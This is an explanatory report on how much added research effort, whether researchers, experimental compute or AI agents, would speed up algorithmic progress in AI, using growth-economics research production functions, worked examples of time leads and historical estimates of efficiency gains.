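# How much extra effort on AI algorithms would speed up AI progress

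## The question, the terms and the size of current research effort

AI companies make their systems more capable mainly by training them with more computing power (compute) and by finding better ways to use the compute they have. Finding those better ways is called algorithmic research. Its result, algorithmic progress, is any improvement in methods, data handling or code that lets developers get more capability from the same compute. Researchers propose a change to a model's design or training data, test it on chips, and keep it if it works. AI systems now do part of this work.

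If a funder, a company or a government put more researchers to work on AI algorithms today, or gave the existing researchers more chips for their experiments, how much sooner would AI reach a given level? The effect can be stated as a speed-up or as a time lead. The speed-up is the pace of progress with the extra effort divided by the pace without it. The time lead is how much earlier developers reach a given level because of the extra effort. For example, if a field moves 10% faster for one year, its speed-up is 1.1 and its time lead at the end of that year is about five weeks.

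People who ask this question have very different amounts of effort in mind. Forecasters want to know what happens once AI systems do large amounts of research, because the return on extra effort largely determines whether automated research would become self-reinforcing, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains in a 2026 newsletter on software progress. Research funders want to know whether a grant for more efficient training methods would produce anything that AI companies would not have produced anyway. A graduate with misgivings about powerful AI may ask how much sooner it would arrive if she worked at a frontier company, one that trains the most capable models. Regulators considering a slowdown need to know how much time they would gain by capping or reducing effort. Proposals of that sort now come from inside the industry. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI,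 wants developers to agree on limits that they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* (2026). One of his reasons is that AI-driven research could bring a surge of advances in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, as soon as 2027.

### Terms and a worked example

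*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency, A, as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If the compute needed halves, A doubles.

Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Compute is measured in floating-point operations, which are elementary steps of arithmetic. Suppose a developer needs 10^25 of these operations to train a model that reaches a certain test score, and a researcher then finds a method that reaches the same score with 5 × 10^24. The developer could now use half the compute, but more often will still use the full 10^25 and get a model that would have needed 2 × 10^25 under the old method. Effective compute has then doubled without the purchase of any new chips.

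If A triples every year, a common estimate, a discovery that doubles A is equivalent to between seven and eight months of ordinary algorithmic progress. But training compute grows as well, by a factor of four to five a year since 2010 on an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Together, these make effective compute grow twelve- to fifteenfold a year, so it doubles in a little over three months. The same discovery therefore gives a lead of more than seven months in algorithms but only about three months in what the models can do. The shorter lead is the relevant one for predicting when a dangerous or useful capability will arrive.

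The saving often varies with the size of the model, although the example treats it as constant. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Some discoveries therefore help little until somebody trains a large model with them, and extra researchers without extra training compute could produce improvements that go mostly unused.

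The word "algorithmic" is also used loosely. Epoch AI argues that much of the measured progress may come from better data, obtained by filtering web text, changing the mix of sources, or training on text written by other models. If so, extra algorithmic research effort might consist largely of building and cleaning datasets.

Experimental compute is the computing power that companies use to test ideas, rather than to do the final training run of a model they release. Research effort, written R, consists of experimental compute, human researchers and AI systems that do research.

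### Average and marginal effects

At the growth rates above, if all algorithmic research stopped, effective compute would grow four- to fivefold a year instead of twelve- to fifteenfold, and only for as long as companies kept adding chips. Dividing this lost growth by the number of researchers gives the average effect of a researcher. But extra effort has a marginal effect, which is what a little more research contributes on top of everything already going on.

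There are good reasons to expect the marginal effect to be smaller. Research managers staff the most promising ideas first, so an additional researcher would work on a less promising one. Separate teams find the same technique within weeks of each other, so some of the extra work would be duplicated. An additional researcher also needs chips, and has to either wait for them or take them from someone else.

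In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, where the pace of progress rises with the square root of research effort, the average researcher accounts for 0.1% of progress. Adding one more researcher, with the usual number of chips, would raise the pace by 0.05%.

The gain shrinks further if the 1,001st researcher arrives without extra chips. Cunningham and colleagues explain that a company that spends its budget well buys staff and chips until the last dollar spent on either brings in the same amount of research. In that case, 1% more of any input raises total research effort by 1% times that input's share of spending. That share is the input's elasticity, which is the percentage change in output that follows from a 1% change in the input. The same paper cites a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With a share of one third, the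 extra researcher raises research effort by 0.033% and the pace of progress by about 0.017%, one sixth of the average effect. Most of this gain disappears if another good candidate would have filled her post.

The rule about spending shares assumes that companies judge correctly what staff and chips are worth. If managers misjudge this, the shares reflect only what the managers believe. Even then, a field can owe most of its progress to research and still gain very little from one more researcher.

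### How much effort there is now

Staff numbers are the easiest figures to find, but they are hard to use because they cover whole companies. Cunningham and colleagues report Epoch AI estimates that total staff at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year over 2023–2025. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the prospectus that the company filed before selling shares to the public. OpenAI had 4,500 in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Republic World's *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026* (2026), whose figures come from two unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times. That plan implies roughly a doubling per year, at the lower end of Epoch AI's range, and includes salespeople and product staff. The number of employees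 at these companies who work on algorithms is unknown, and the number of researchers need not grow at the same rate as total staff.

OpenAI's UK arm spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff in 2025, or about £2.3 million each, mostly in salaries and share awards (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). The value of share awards rises with the company's valuation, and a small foreign branch may not be typical. As a rough guide, though, adding 10% to a workforce of 5,300 would cost about £1.2 billion a year at that average.

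For compute, the best-documented case is OpenAI in 2024. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the company spent about $5 billion on research and development compute that year, and that only 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of models it released. They also found low shares at two much smaller Chinese companies whose stock-market filings disclosed the totals: 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai.

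The other 90% covers experiments, but also generating synthetic training data and training models that the company never releases. It includes rehearsals for the final run too, because Epoch AI's original breakdown of OpenAI's spending classed only the run that produced the released version as final. Experiments also account for a smaller share of computation than of spending because, as Denain and Wu point out, they leave chips idle more often than a final run does, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Even with generous deductions for all this, experiments probably used several times as much compute as the runs that produced OpenAI's products.

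These budgets are growing fast. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The published figures for 2026 cover all uses of compute, including answering customers' queries. According to Epoch AI's guide to who uses AI chips, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 budget for all compute. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were $8.95 billion between January and June 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion of the same months in 2025, according to prospectus figures reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build frontier AI* (2026). Dollar figures understate the growth in compute because the price of computation keeps falling. Another Epoch AI estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues use, is that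 the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months.

AI systems have become an input beside people and experimental compute. Researchers hand work to coding agents, programs that write and run code over many steps with little supervision. OpenAI logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human research labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026); in June, agent effort had still been below the human total. By October each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent time per calendar day, eleven times the May level, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports. (The two ratios have different denominators, so the step from 3.1 to 5.7 is not a growth rate.)

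The cost of researchers' AI agents is no longer trivial. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), valued the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day and use at the 90th percentile at $23,000, at the prices outside customers pay. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000 and $5.75 million. The heaviest users' agents would cost more, at list price, than an average member of the UK staff.

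An agent-workday is worth less than a researcher's day. In October the agents succeeded on their own at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. In September, OpenAI had warned in its first report titled *Research acceleration* (2026) that the overall pace of progress would probably not keep up with its measures of agent use. The Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki attributes the company's faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. Research staff still value the agents highly. OpenAI asked them, in separate questions, how much of their team's compute or headcount they would give up to keep the agents for three months, and the median answers were 30% of compute and 40% of headcount.

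Agents also make it harder to separate labour from compute, since they run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 OpenAI statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. They found no data on the share of research spending that goes to agents at any company, and their own calculation assumes that total research effort triples each year. If agents already contribute substantially to research, the true growth rate is higher.

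### Why a fixed addition shrinks, and four sizes of addition

When a field grows this fast, a fixed addition to it soon becomes relatively small. A foundation that pays for 100 researchers in a field of 1,000 adds 10% to the staff. If research effort triples every year, the same 100 researchers add 3.3% after one year, 1.1% after two and 0.4% after three. The additions in all later years sum to 5%, half of the first year's. To keep adding 10%, the foundation would have to triple its budget every year along with the companies.

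Timing therefore matters almost as much as size. Adding 100 researchers today would be a larger proportional increase than adding 250 a year from now. Cunningham and colleagues note that power supply, capital or the size of the economy may come to constrain compute. If growth slowed as a result, a fixed addition would shrink more slowly as a share of the total.

The percentage increase in effort also depends on whose effort is the baseline. A company that doubles its own research staff adds a much smaller percentage to the whole field's effort, and it may add nothing if it hires the new people from its rivals. This report counts only counterfactual effort, meaning effort that would not have happened otherwise, minus any effort it displaces.

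The table shows four sizes of added research effort, which cover most of the cases people have in mind. For each, it gives the immediate speed-up under two simple assumptions, neither of which is an estimate, and the time ordinary threefold growth takes to add the same amount. The calculations assume that people, agents and compute all rise together, and that the single researcher is in a field of 5,000, a round number chosen for illustration.

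| Addition to research effort | Speed-up if pace is proportional to effort | Speed-up if pace follows the square root of effort | Time for ordinary growth to add as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher among 5,000 | 1.0002 | 1.0001 | about an hour and a half |
| 10% more | 1.10 | 1.05 | about a month |
| A doubling | 2.0 | 1.41 | seven to eight months |
| Tenfold | 10 | 3.2 | just over two years |

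One researcher, at the top of the table, has a tiny effect under either assumption, so the choice between them hardly matters in absolute terms. In practice, her effect depends on who she is and who would have done the work in her place. For a 10% increase, the question is how much the pace of progress responds to a small change in total effort. Past variation in effort can in principle show this. A doubling is large enough for shortages to show, particularly if the number of researchers doubles but their supply of chips does not.

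For a tenfold increase, the two assumptions differ by a factor of three, and the form the added effort takes matters even more. No company could hire ten times its present research staff within a year. AI systems doing research could supply that much labour much sooner, but they would not also increase experimental compute tenfold.

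## Theory: how added effort changes the pace of progress

The proportional rule and the square-root rule are two cases of one formula from growth economics. Growth models of the early 1990s implied that adding researchers would permanently raise an economy's growth rate. Jones argued in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) that the record of the industrialized countries contradicts this. He reported in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021) that the number of researchers in the United States has multiplied since the 1930s, while productivity growth has held steady or declined. In the formula he proposed instead, the pace of progress depends on both research effort and the progress already made.

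### The research production function

Cunningham and colleagues apply Jones's formula to AI by letting A stand for algorithmic efficiency. With R for research effort, it reads:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Economists call this a research production function because it relates the output of research to its inputs. The left-hand side is the pace of algorithmic progress. θ is a constant that sets the units, and it cancels out when comparing two levels of effort. Growth rates in the formula are continuous, so a quantity that triples every year has a growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.10, where ln is the natural logarithm. A quantity with growth rate g takes ln(m)/g years to grow m-fold.

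The term R^λ describes how the pace of progress immediately responds to effort. If the duplication parameter λ is 1, doubling effort doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, the pace grows with the square root of effort, so doubling effort raises it by a factor of 1.41. Economists call this shortfall "stepping on toes". It arises when two teams unknowingly test the same idea, or when one team cannot choose its next experiment until another has finished. The loss applies only to work done at the same time. With λ at 0.5, one researcher working for ten years contributes ten units of progress, while ten researchers working for one year contribute only 3.2.

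The term A^(−β) slows progress as algorithms improve. With constant effort, each doubling of A takes 2^β times as long as the one before. If the depletion parameter β is 0.42, each doubling takes a third longer than the last. β is a net effect, because past discoveries give researchers better tools but also use up the easy ideas. Computer chips are a mild case. Jones reports that the research effort needed to double the density of transistors on a chip rose 18-fold over roughly fifty years from the early 1970s, which implies a β of about 0.2. He gives a β of about 3 for the American economy as a whole, and 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. Part of this spread comes from what A measures, since doubling the yield of a field is a much larger achievement than doubling the density of a chip.

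*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) recommends the formula for fields in which exponentially growing effort should eventually produce exponential growth in A. AI algorithms seem to be such a field, since effort has grown by a large factor every year and Cunningham and colleagues describe the past rate of algorithmic progress as smooth and steady. But a formula that fits a steady trend can still be inaccurate far from it. Cunningham and colleagues' version does not assume that λ and β stay constant, so values that hold for a 10% increase in effort may not hold for a tenfold increase.

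### The return to research effort

When A doubles, the depletion term cuts the pace of progress to 1/2^β of what it was. To restore the old pace, R^λ has to rise by a factor of 2^β, so effort has to rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ). Equivalently, twice the effort can sustain the old pace at a level of A that is 2^(λ/β) times as high. The exponent λ/β is the return to research effort, r. If r is 1.2, effort has to rise 1.78-fold each time A doubles to keep the pace constant.

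Growth rates give the same result. When effort grows at the rate g_R, it pushes the pace up at the rate λ × g_R. When algorithms improve at the rate g_A, depletion pulls the pace down at the rate β × g_A. Under steady growth the pace does not change, so the two must be equal:

λ × g_R = β × g_A, and therefore r = λ/β = g_A/g_R

A field that is off this path gradually returns to it. If algorithms improve faster than r × g_R, depletion outweighs the growth in effort and the pace falls. If they improve more slowly, the pace rises. Researchers can therefore estimate r from just two historical growth rates, those of A and of effort. If A grows threefold a year and effort 2.5-fold, r is ln 3 / ln 2.5 = 1.10 / 0.92, or about 1.2.

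An estimate of the ratio r alone cannot give the effect of added effort over the next year or two. For example, a field with λ = 1 and β = 0.83 has the same r as one with λ = 0.25 and β = 0.21, and under steady growth their histories look identical. But researchers in the first field lose nothing by working in parallel and run out of ideas fairly quickly, while those in the second duplicate much of one another's work and run out of ideas more slowly. Added effort would therefore speed up progress sooner in the first field.

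### What a permanent increase in effort achieves

Suppose research effort jumps to m times its baseline, then keeps growing at the old rate g_R. On the first day, A is the same as it would have been without the jump, so the immediate speed-up in the pace of progress is a factor of m^λ.

The speed-up then fades. Faster progress lifts A above its baseline path, so depletion slows progress more than it otherwise would. This continues until A is m^r times its baseline level. By then, depletion has cut the pace by a factor of (m^r)^β = m^λ, which cancels the whole effect of the extra effort. The field still has m times as many inputs but advances no faster than it would on the baseline path. In Jones's terms, more effort has a "level effect" but no lasting growth effect.

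A level effect can still be large. By Jones's accounting, more than 80% of American growth in income per person since the 1950s came from changes with level effects, such as more schooling and a larger share of people in research. These can't rise forever, but together they drove growth for decades. How quickly a speed-up fades depends on β times the baseline growth rate. Jones calculates that an economy growing at 4% a year, with a long-run rate of 1%, would lose half of the excess growth in seven years if β is 3 and in 112 years if β is 0.2. When algorithms triple in efficiency every year, researchers use up the easy ideas much sooner, and half of an increase in pace can disappear in little more than a year.

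An m-fold increase in effort can put algorithms at most ln(m)/g_R years ahead of schedule, which is how long effort would have taken to grow m-fold without the increase. A field that gets the increase today has the effort it would otherwise have had ln(m)/g_R years from now, and its effort stays ahead of the old schedule by the same interval. Its algorithms are not that far ahead at first, because by the later date the baseline field would also have done several more months of research and had better algorithms. The lead in algorithms grows toward the limit over time but never exceeds it.

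This limit does not contain λ or β, and it would hold for other formulas too, as long as more effort always speeds up progress and the baseline grows at a steady rate. The limit depends heavily on that rate, and slower growth raises it. If effort grew by only 20% a year, a doubling could bring progress forward by up to 3.8 years. If effort did not grow at all, the baseline would never catch up, and the lead would widen for as long as the extra researchers kept working.

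To find the lead along the way, one has to solve the formula for A. Erdil and colleagues do this by multiplying both sides by A^β, which gives:

rate of change of A^β = β × θ × R^λ

A^β thus works as a running total of research, to which every year adds an amount proportional to R^λ. Set the total at 1 on the day of the increase. In the baseline it grows at the rate λ × g_R, so after t years it stands at e^(λ g_R t), where e is 2.718, the base of natural logarithms. With m times the effort, every addition is m^λ times as large, and the total after t years is:

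1 + m^λ × (e^(λ g_R t) − 1)

The time lead is the extra time that the baseline would need to reach this total. Setting the two totals equal and solving gives:

time lead after t years = ln[m^λ − (m^λ − 1) × e^(−λ g_R t)] / (λ g_R)

As t grows, the last term in the bracket goes to zero and the lead approaches ln(m^λ)/(λ g_R). The λs cancel, leaving ln(m)/g_R, the same limit found by comparing dates.

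### An example: doubling research effort

In this example, A grows threefold a year in some field, r is 1.2, λ is 0.5, and someone doubles research effort. The value of r is the median that Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses to model AI systems that take over the improvement of AI software. That median describes the return on research labour alone, adjusted for compute and for AI systems becoming smarter, so the example uses it only as a plausible value for research effort as a whole. The results are calculated from the model, not observed.

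These assumptions imply that baseline effort grows at a rate of 1.10/1.2 = 0.92, or 2.5-fold a year, and that β is 0.5/1.2 = 0.42. Doubling effort initially speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.5, or 1.41. In the first year, the running total rises from 1 to 1.58 in the baseline. With doubled effort it gains 1.41 times as much and reaches 1.82. The baseline would take 1.31 years to reach that level, so the lead after one year is 0.31 years, or 113 days. In the long run, the lead approaches ln(2)/0.92 = 0.76 years, or about nine months. As a check, A should end up 2^1.2 = 2.3 times its baseline level, and nine months of ordinary threefold annual growth also multiplies A by 2.3.

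The table shows how the field changes over time. The last column shows the effect of a burst, in which effort doubles for one year and then returns to its old path.

| Years after the increase | Pace relative to baseline | A relative to baseline | Time lead, permanent doubling | Time lead, one-year burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0 days | 0 days |
| 1 | 1.23 | 1.40 | 113 days | 113 days |
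| 2 | 1.13 | 1.70 | 177 days | 73 days |
| 3 | 1.08 | 1.91 | 215 days | 47 days |
| 5 | 1.03 | 2.14 | 252 days | 19 days |
| In the long run | 1.00 | 2.30 | about nine months | none |

The pace column refers to the permanent doubling. Half of the increase in pace disappears within fourteen months. Most of the lead builds up in the first three years. During that time, the field spends twice as much on research as it otherwise would, and this spending has to grow 2.5-fold every year.

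The burst does worse because its lead shrinks. When the extra researchers leave, the field has better algorithms but fewer easy ideas left, and the remaining staff advance at 0.87 times the baseline pace. Meanwhile, the baseline field keeps growing, and within a few years it does so much research that one extra year of earlier work makes little difference. In the model, a one-time project can't move the field ahead permanently unless it yields something that ordinary research would never have found.

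A fixed addition falls between the two cases. If the foundation with 100 researchers in a field of 1,000 also pays for their chips and never expands the group, its lead in the same model peaks at about ten days, roughly eighteen months after the start, and then declines. If the group instead grew with the field, so that it always added 10%, the lead would be 14 days after one year and would approach 38 days. A permanent tenfold increase would at first make progress 3.2 times as fast, and the lead would be about fifteen months after one year and would approach two and a half years.

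The same arithmetic applies to cuts in effort. If a regulator permanently halved research effort, algorithms would be 91 days behind schedule after one year, and the delay would approach the same nine months.

With r still at 1.2, changing λ affects how quickly the lead builds up but not its nine-month limit. The lead after one year is 61 days if λ is 0.25 and 187 days if λ is 1. Changing r does change the limit, because if A still grows threefold a year, a different r implies a different growth rate of effort. If effort triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, r is 1 and the limit for a doubling of effort falls to between seven and eight months.

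These leads are all in algorithms, and the lead in what AI models can do is shorter. A 2.3-fold gain in A equals about four months of growth in effective compute at the rate given earlier, so the permanent doubling in this example brings a given capability forward by at most about four months.

### Adding researchers without adding chips

So far labour and chips have increased together. To work out what labour adds alone, economists write R as a function of research labour, L, and experimental compute, E. The simplest choice is the Cobb–Douglas function:

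R = L^α × E^(1−α)

Here α is the elasticity of R to labour, which equals labour's share of research spending if companies divide their budgets well. If L rises m-fold and E does not change, R rises only by a factor of m^α, so m^α replaces m in every earlier result. The immediate speed-up becomes m^(αλ), the final gain in A m^(αr), and the limit on the time lead α × ln(m)/g_R.

If the share for salaries is one-third, the figure Cunningham and colleagues cite, doubling the number of researchers raises R by 26%, and the pace rises by 12% instead of 41%. After one year the lead is 35 days instead of 113, and it approaches three months instead of nine. Forethought makes the same correction when it multiplies the return to research by α before asking what AI labour could do with a fixed stock of chips.

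In the Cobb–Douglas function, adding researchers can raise R without limit, even if compute stays fixed. With a share of one third, a millionfold increase in researchers would raise R a hundredfold. Whether this is plausible depends on how far thought can replace experiments. More researchers could plan experiments more carefully, learn more from small ones and stop hopeless ones early. But they would still have to test their ideas, which takes compute.

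The constant-elasticity function allows for different degrees of replacement. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, place it inside Jones's formula, in the position of R. With equal weights on the two inputs, and with L and E both measured relative to their present levels, it is:

R = [½ × L^ρ + ½ × E^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

σ is the elasticity of substitution. At σ = 1 the function turns into Cobb–Douglas. Above 1, either input can largely stand in for the other. Below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ gets smaller as L grows and disappears when L is unlimited. What remains is (½)^(1/ρ), or 2^(σ/(1−σ)), times the present level of R. That is a ceiling, and no number of researchers can lift R above it while compute stays fixed.

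| σ | R with twice the researchers | With 10 times | With 100 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 1.37 | 2.31 | 3.31 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.77 | 5.99 | 32 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 1.41 | 3.16 | 10 | none |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the same ceilings as the last column, but applies the function directly to the pace of progress, so that at σ = 0.83 progress could become 32 times as fast as today. If the function instead describes R, as in Whitfill and Wu's version, duplicated work reduces the speed-up further. With λ at 0.5, a 32-fold rise in R makes progress 5.7 times as fast, and the other two ceilings correspond to speed-ups of 1.41 and 2.

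If effort otherwise grows 2.5-fold a year, unlimited researchers would bring algorithms forward by at most nine months at σ = 0.5, the same gain as from doubling both researchers and chips. The maximum rises to eighteen months at σ = 0.67 and 3.8 years at σ = 0.83.

For small additions of researchers, σ hardly matters. Across the table's values of σ, doubling the number of researchers raises R by 33% to 41%, and adding 10% more raises it by 4.8% to 4.9%. Near the present mix of inputs, the response depends almost entirely on labour's share, and σ becomes the main factor only when the mix changes a great deal. This also makes σ hard to measure. Forethought points out that most economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while AI systems could raise it by several orders of magnitude.

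The equal weights are also an assumption, and they favour labour. They imply that researchers account for half of research spending at the starting point. If the share is one third, the ceiling falls from 2 to 1.5 at σ = 0.5, from 4 to 2.25 at σ = 0.67, and from 32 to 7.6 at σ = 0.83. The function also implies that if unlimited researchers with today's chips soon hit a ceiling, so would unlimited chips with today's researchers.

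Forethought gives several reasons to doubt that the ceilings are as low as figures from other industries suggest. One is that long-run estimates of σ are higher than short-run ones. A factory that suddenly gets twice the workers has no room for them, but its managers can redesign production around them over some years. AI companies might reorganize their research in a similar way if labour became abundant, and fast-working AI systems might do it in weeks. The low short-run value would apply until they had done so. Another reason is that researchers can shift their effort to kinds of progress that need few large experiments, such as better software around an existing model.

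Researchers also disagree about what E should count. Better algorithms let researchers run an experiment of a given quality with less compute. If E counts experiments of a given quality, it grows even when the number of chips does not, and the ceiling, which assumes a fixed E, no longer follows. Whitfill and Wu also consider the possibility that only experiments close in size to the largest models are informative. For this case, they measure E as research compute divided by the compute of the largest training runs. Algorithmic progress then does not raise E, because it makes both amounts of compute go equally further, and a company whose training runs grow as fast as its research compute can never run more of these experiments. Forethought objects that such experiments have become much scarcer over the past ten years without algorithmic progress slowing down. This is evidence against a strict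 dependence on large experiments, but it does not rule out a milder one, because companies were hiring quickly throughout those years and the added researchers could have made up for the scarcity. Whitfill and Wu's data from AI companies support opposite conclusions depending on which definition of E they use.

### Breakthroughs, talent and delays

The formula produces smooth curves, but research often advances in jumps. Erdil and colleagues show this with Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose efficiency rose gradually for years and then jumped in 2020, when its developers introduced neural networks. They add random jumps to Jones's formula to handle such cases. If rare discoveries make up much of the progress in AI, a lead of 113 days is an average over very unequal outcomes. In most cases the extra researchers would gain a few weeks, and in a few they would discover something years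 before the field otherwise would have. Forethought's model also leaves out the possibility that the present approach to AI stops yielding improvements or gives way to a different one. Forethought notes that the model therefore understates the chance of extreme results in both directions.

Software efficiency may also have a limit. In Forethought's model, r declines as algorithms approach the highest efficiency physically possible, and reaches zero there. Near such a limit, extra effort could still make an improvement arrive sooner, but it would no longer raise A's final level.

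Using R means treating researchers as interchangeable. Erdil and colleagues cite work suggesting that the next person a field hires may be less productive than its average member, in which case effort rises by less than spending. If the second half of a doubled research effort were only half as productive as the first, m would be 1.5, and the limit on the lead would fall from nine months to a little over five. Adding exceptional researchers would raise the limit instead. Forethought similarly argues that AI labour may be smarter and faster than human labour as well as more plentiful, whereas economic estimates of σ cover only changes in the number of workers.

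The formula also fits a whole field better than a single company, because companies use methods that others have published. Jones makes a similar point about countries, noting that nobody believes Luxembourg's growth comes only from what its own researchers invent.

Finally, the formula assumes that added effort takes effect at once, but new researchers need months to learn a company's systems. If the extra effort in the example took six months to become productive, the lead one year after the money arrived would be 65 days instead of 113. The nine-month limit would not change, but any given lead would take six months longer to reach. The example also assumes that only people determine the amount of effort, although AI systems now contribute to R and improve along with A.

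## Historical data: how fast algorithms improved as research effort grew

Most published values of r come from historical data. Researchers divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over the same period.

The division is exact only when growing effort and depletion are in balance. Erdil and colleagues call it the naive method and recommend it for rough calculations. With detailed data, they prefer maximum likelihood, which finds the values of λ and β that make the actual history most probable. When the only figure for output is an average over ten or twenty years, they use Bayesian inference, which starts from a very wide range of possible values and gives more weight to those that fit the average.

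### Research outside AI

The usual comparison is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb compare research input with research output in the American economy and in several industries. As Chan, Winter and colleagues summarize the result in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), maintaining the same rate of progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development took substantially more research labour as the easy discoveries ran out.

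For the economy as a whole, the measure of output is total factor productivity, which is how much the United States produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Between 1948 and 2014 it grew by 1.41% a year, while research input grew by 5.15%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27. Bloom and his co-authors got 0.32 by a different method, assuming λ is 1, and Erdil and colleagues got 0.25 from a maximum likelihood fit. At these values, permanently doubling American research input would eventually raise productivity by 19% to 25%.

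Computer hardware has had a far higher r. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of about 7 for hardware in general and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, and warns that both may be too high. The record outside AI gives good reason to expect depletion in any field, but little guidance on the value of r, which could be anywhere from a quarter to seven.

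The economy-wide result also has a weak statistical basis. Bloom and his co-authors estimated the number of researchers by dividing investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. Erdil and colleagues tested whether this series helps explain productivity and could not rule out a λ of zero (p = 0.13). They think anyone who believes that a growing number of researchers raised American productivity must have other grounds for that belief.

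Bloom and his co-authors left out some cases because they could not match research effort to output. The price of light, for example, fell because of better generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they did not know how to add up the research behind all of these. AI presents the same problem, since methods from one branch of the field are regularly used in another.

### How fast AI algorithms have improved

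The first measurements covered programs that recognize objects in images. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown looked for the least training compute needed each year to reach a fixed level of accuracy. According to Forethought's summary of this OpenAI work, the compute needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Rougher OpenAI analyses over shorter periods gave halving times of four to six months for translation, four months for the board game Go and 25 days for the video game Dota.

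In *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model that predicts performance from training resources, and attributed the remaining improvement over time to algorithms. For 2012 to 2022 they found a halving time of nine months, which implies that A grew 2.5-fold a year. The other method implies 1.7-fold growth a year in the same field over almost the same decade.

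Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues extended the statistical approach to language models in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). Using data from 2012 to 2023, they estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to fourteen months. The common figure of a threefold efficiency gain per year comes from this estimate. The confidence interval is equivalent to a yearly gain of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range of two- to sixfold.

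*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that two figures from other sources agree with this rate. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year. An analysis of open-model prices, adjusted for the fall in hardware prices, put it at threefold.

Estimates that include newer models tend to be higher. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025. It fitted a line to those that reached a given capability level with less training compute than any earlier model, and found that the compute required fell 16- to 60-fold a year. A similar analysis in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gave yearly reductions from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but the paper describes this method as quite unreliable. Chan and colleagues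 take a doubling time of 4.5 months from the same paper, which is a little over sixfold a year.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who also led the 2024 study of language models, gives a best guess that algorithms improve tenfold a year across all stages of training combined. His 80% interval runs from twofold to fifty-fold, and he says his answer might change from one day to the next. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds an improvement of only about 1.6-fold a year when the training data and model size stay fixed.

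### Why the measured rates differ

Much of the difference comes from what each estimate covers. The threefold figure is for pretraining. Developers have since put a great deal of work into post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant or a system that reasons step by step. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports an informal estimate from Anthropic that post-training improvements contribute a further threefold a year. Together, the two would give a ninefold gain a year, close to Ho's best guess. But Epoch AI notes that companies publish too little about post-training compute to establish a reliable trend. Gundlach's 1.6-fold figure also leaves out better data, which may account for most of the gains.

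Catch-up estimates such as MIRI's measure how little compute a developer needs to match a capability that somebody else has already reached. The later developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. The small model's compute total leaves out the compute used to train the large one, so part of the apparent efficiency gain comes from someone else's compute. Catch-up rates therefore deserve less weight in estimating how much sooner added effort would improve the best models.

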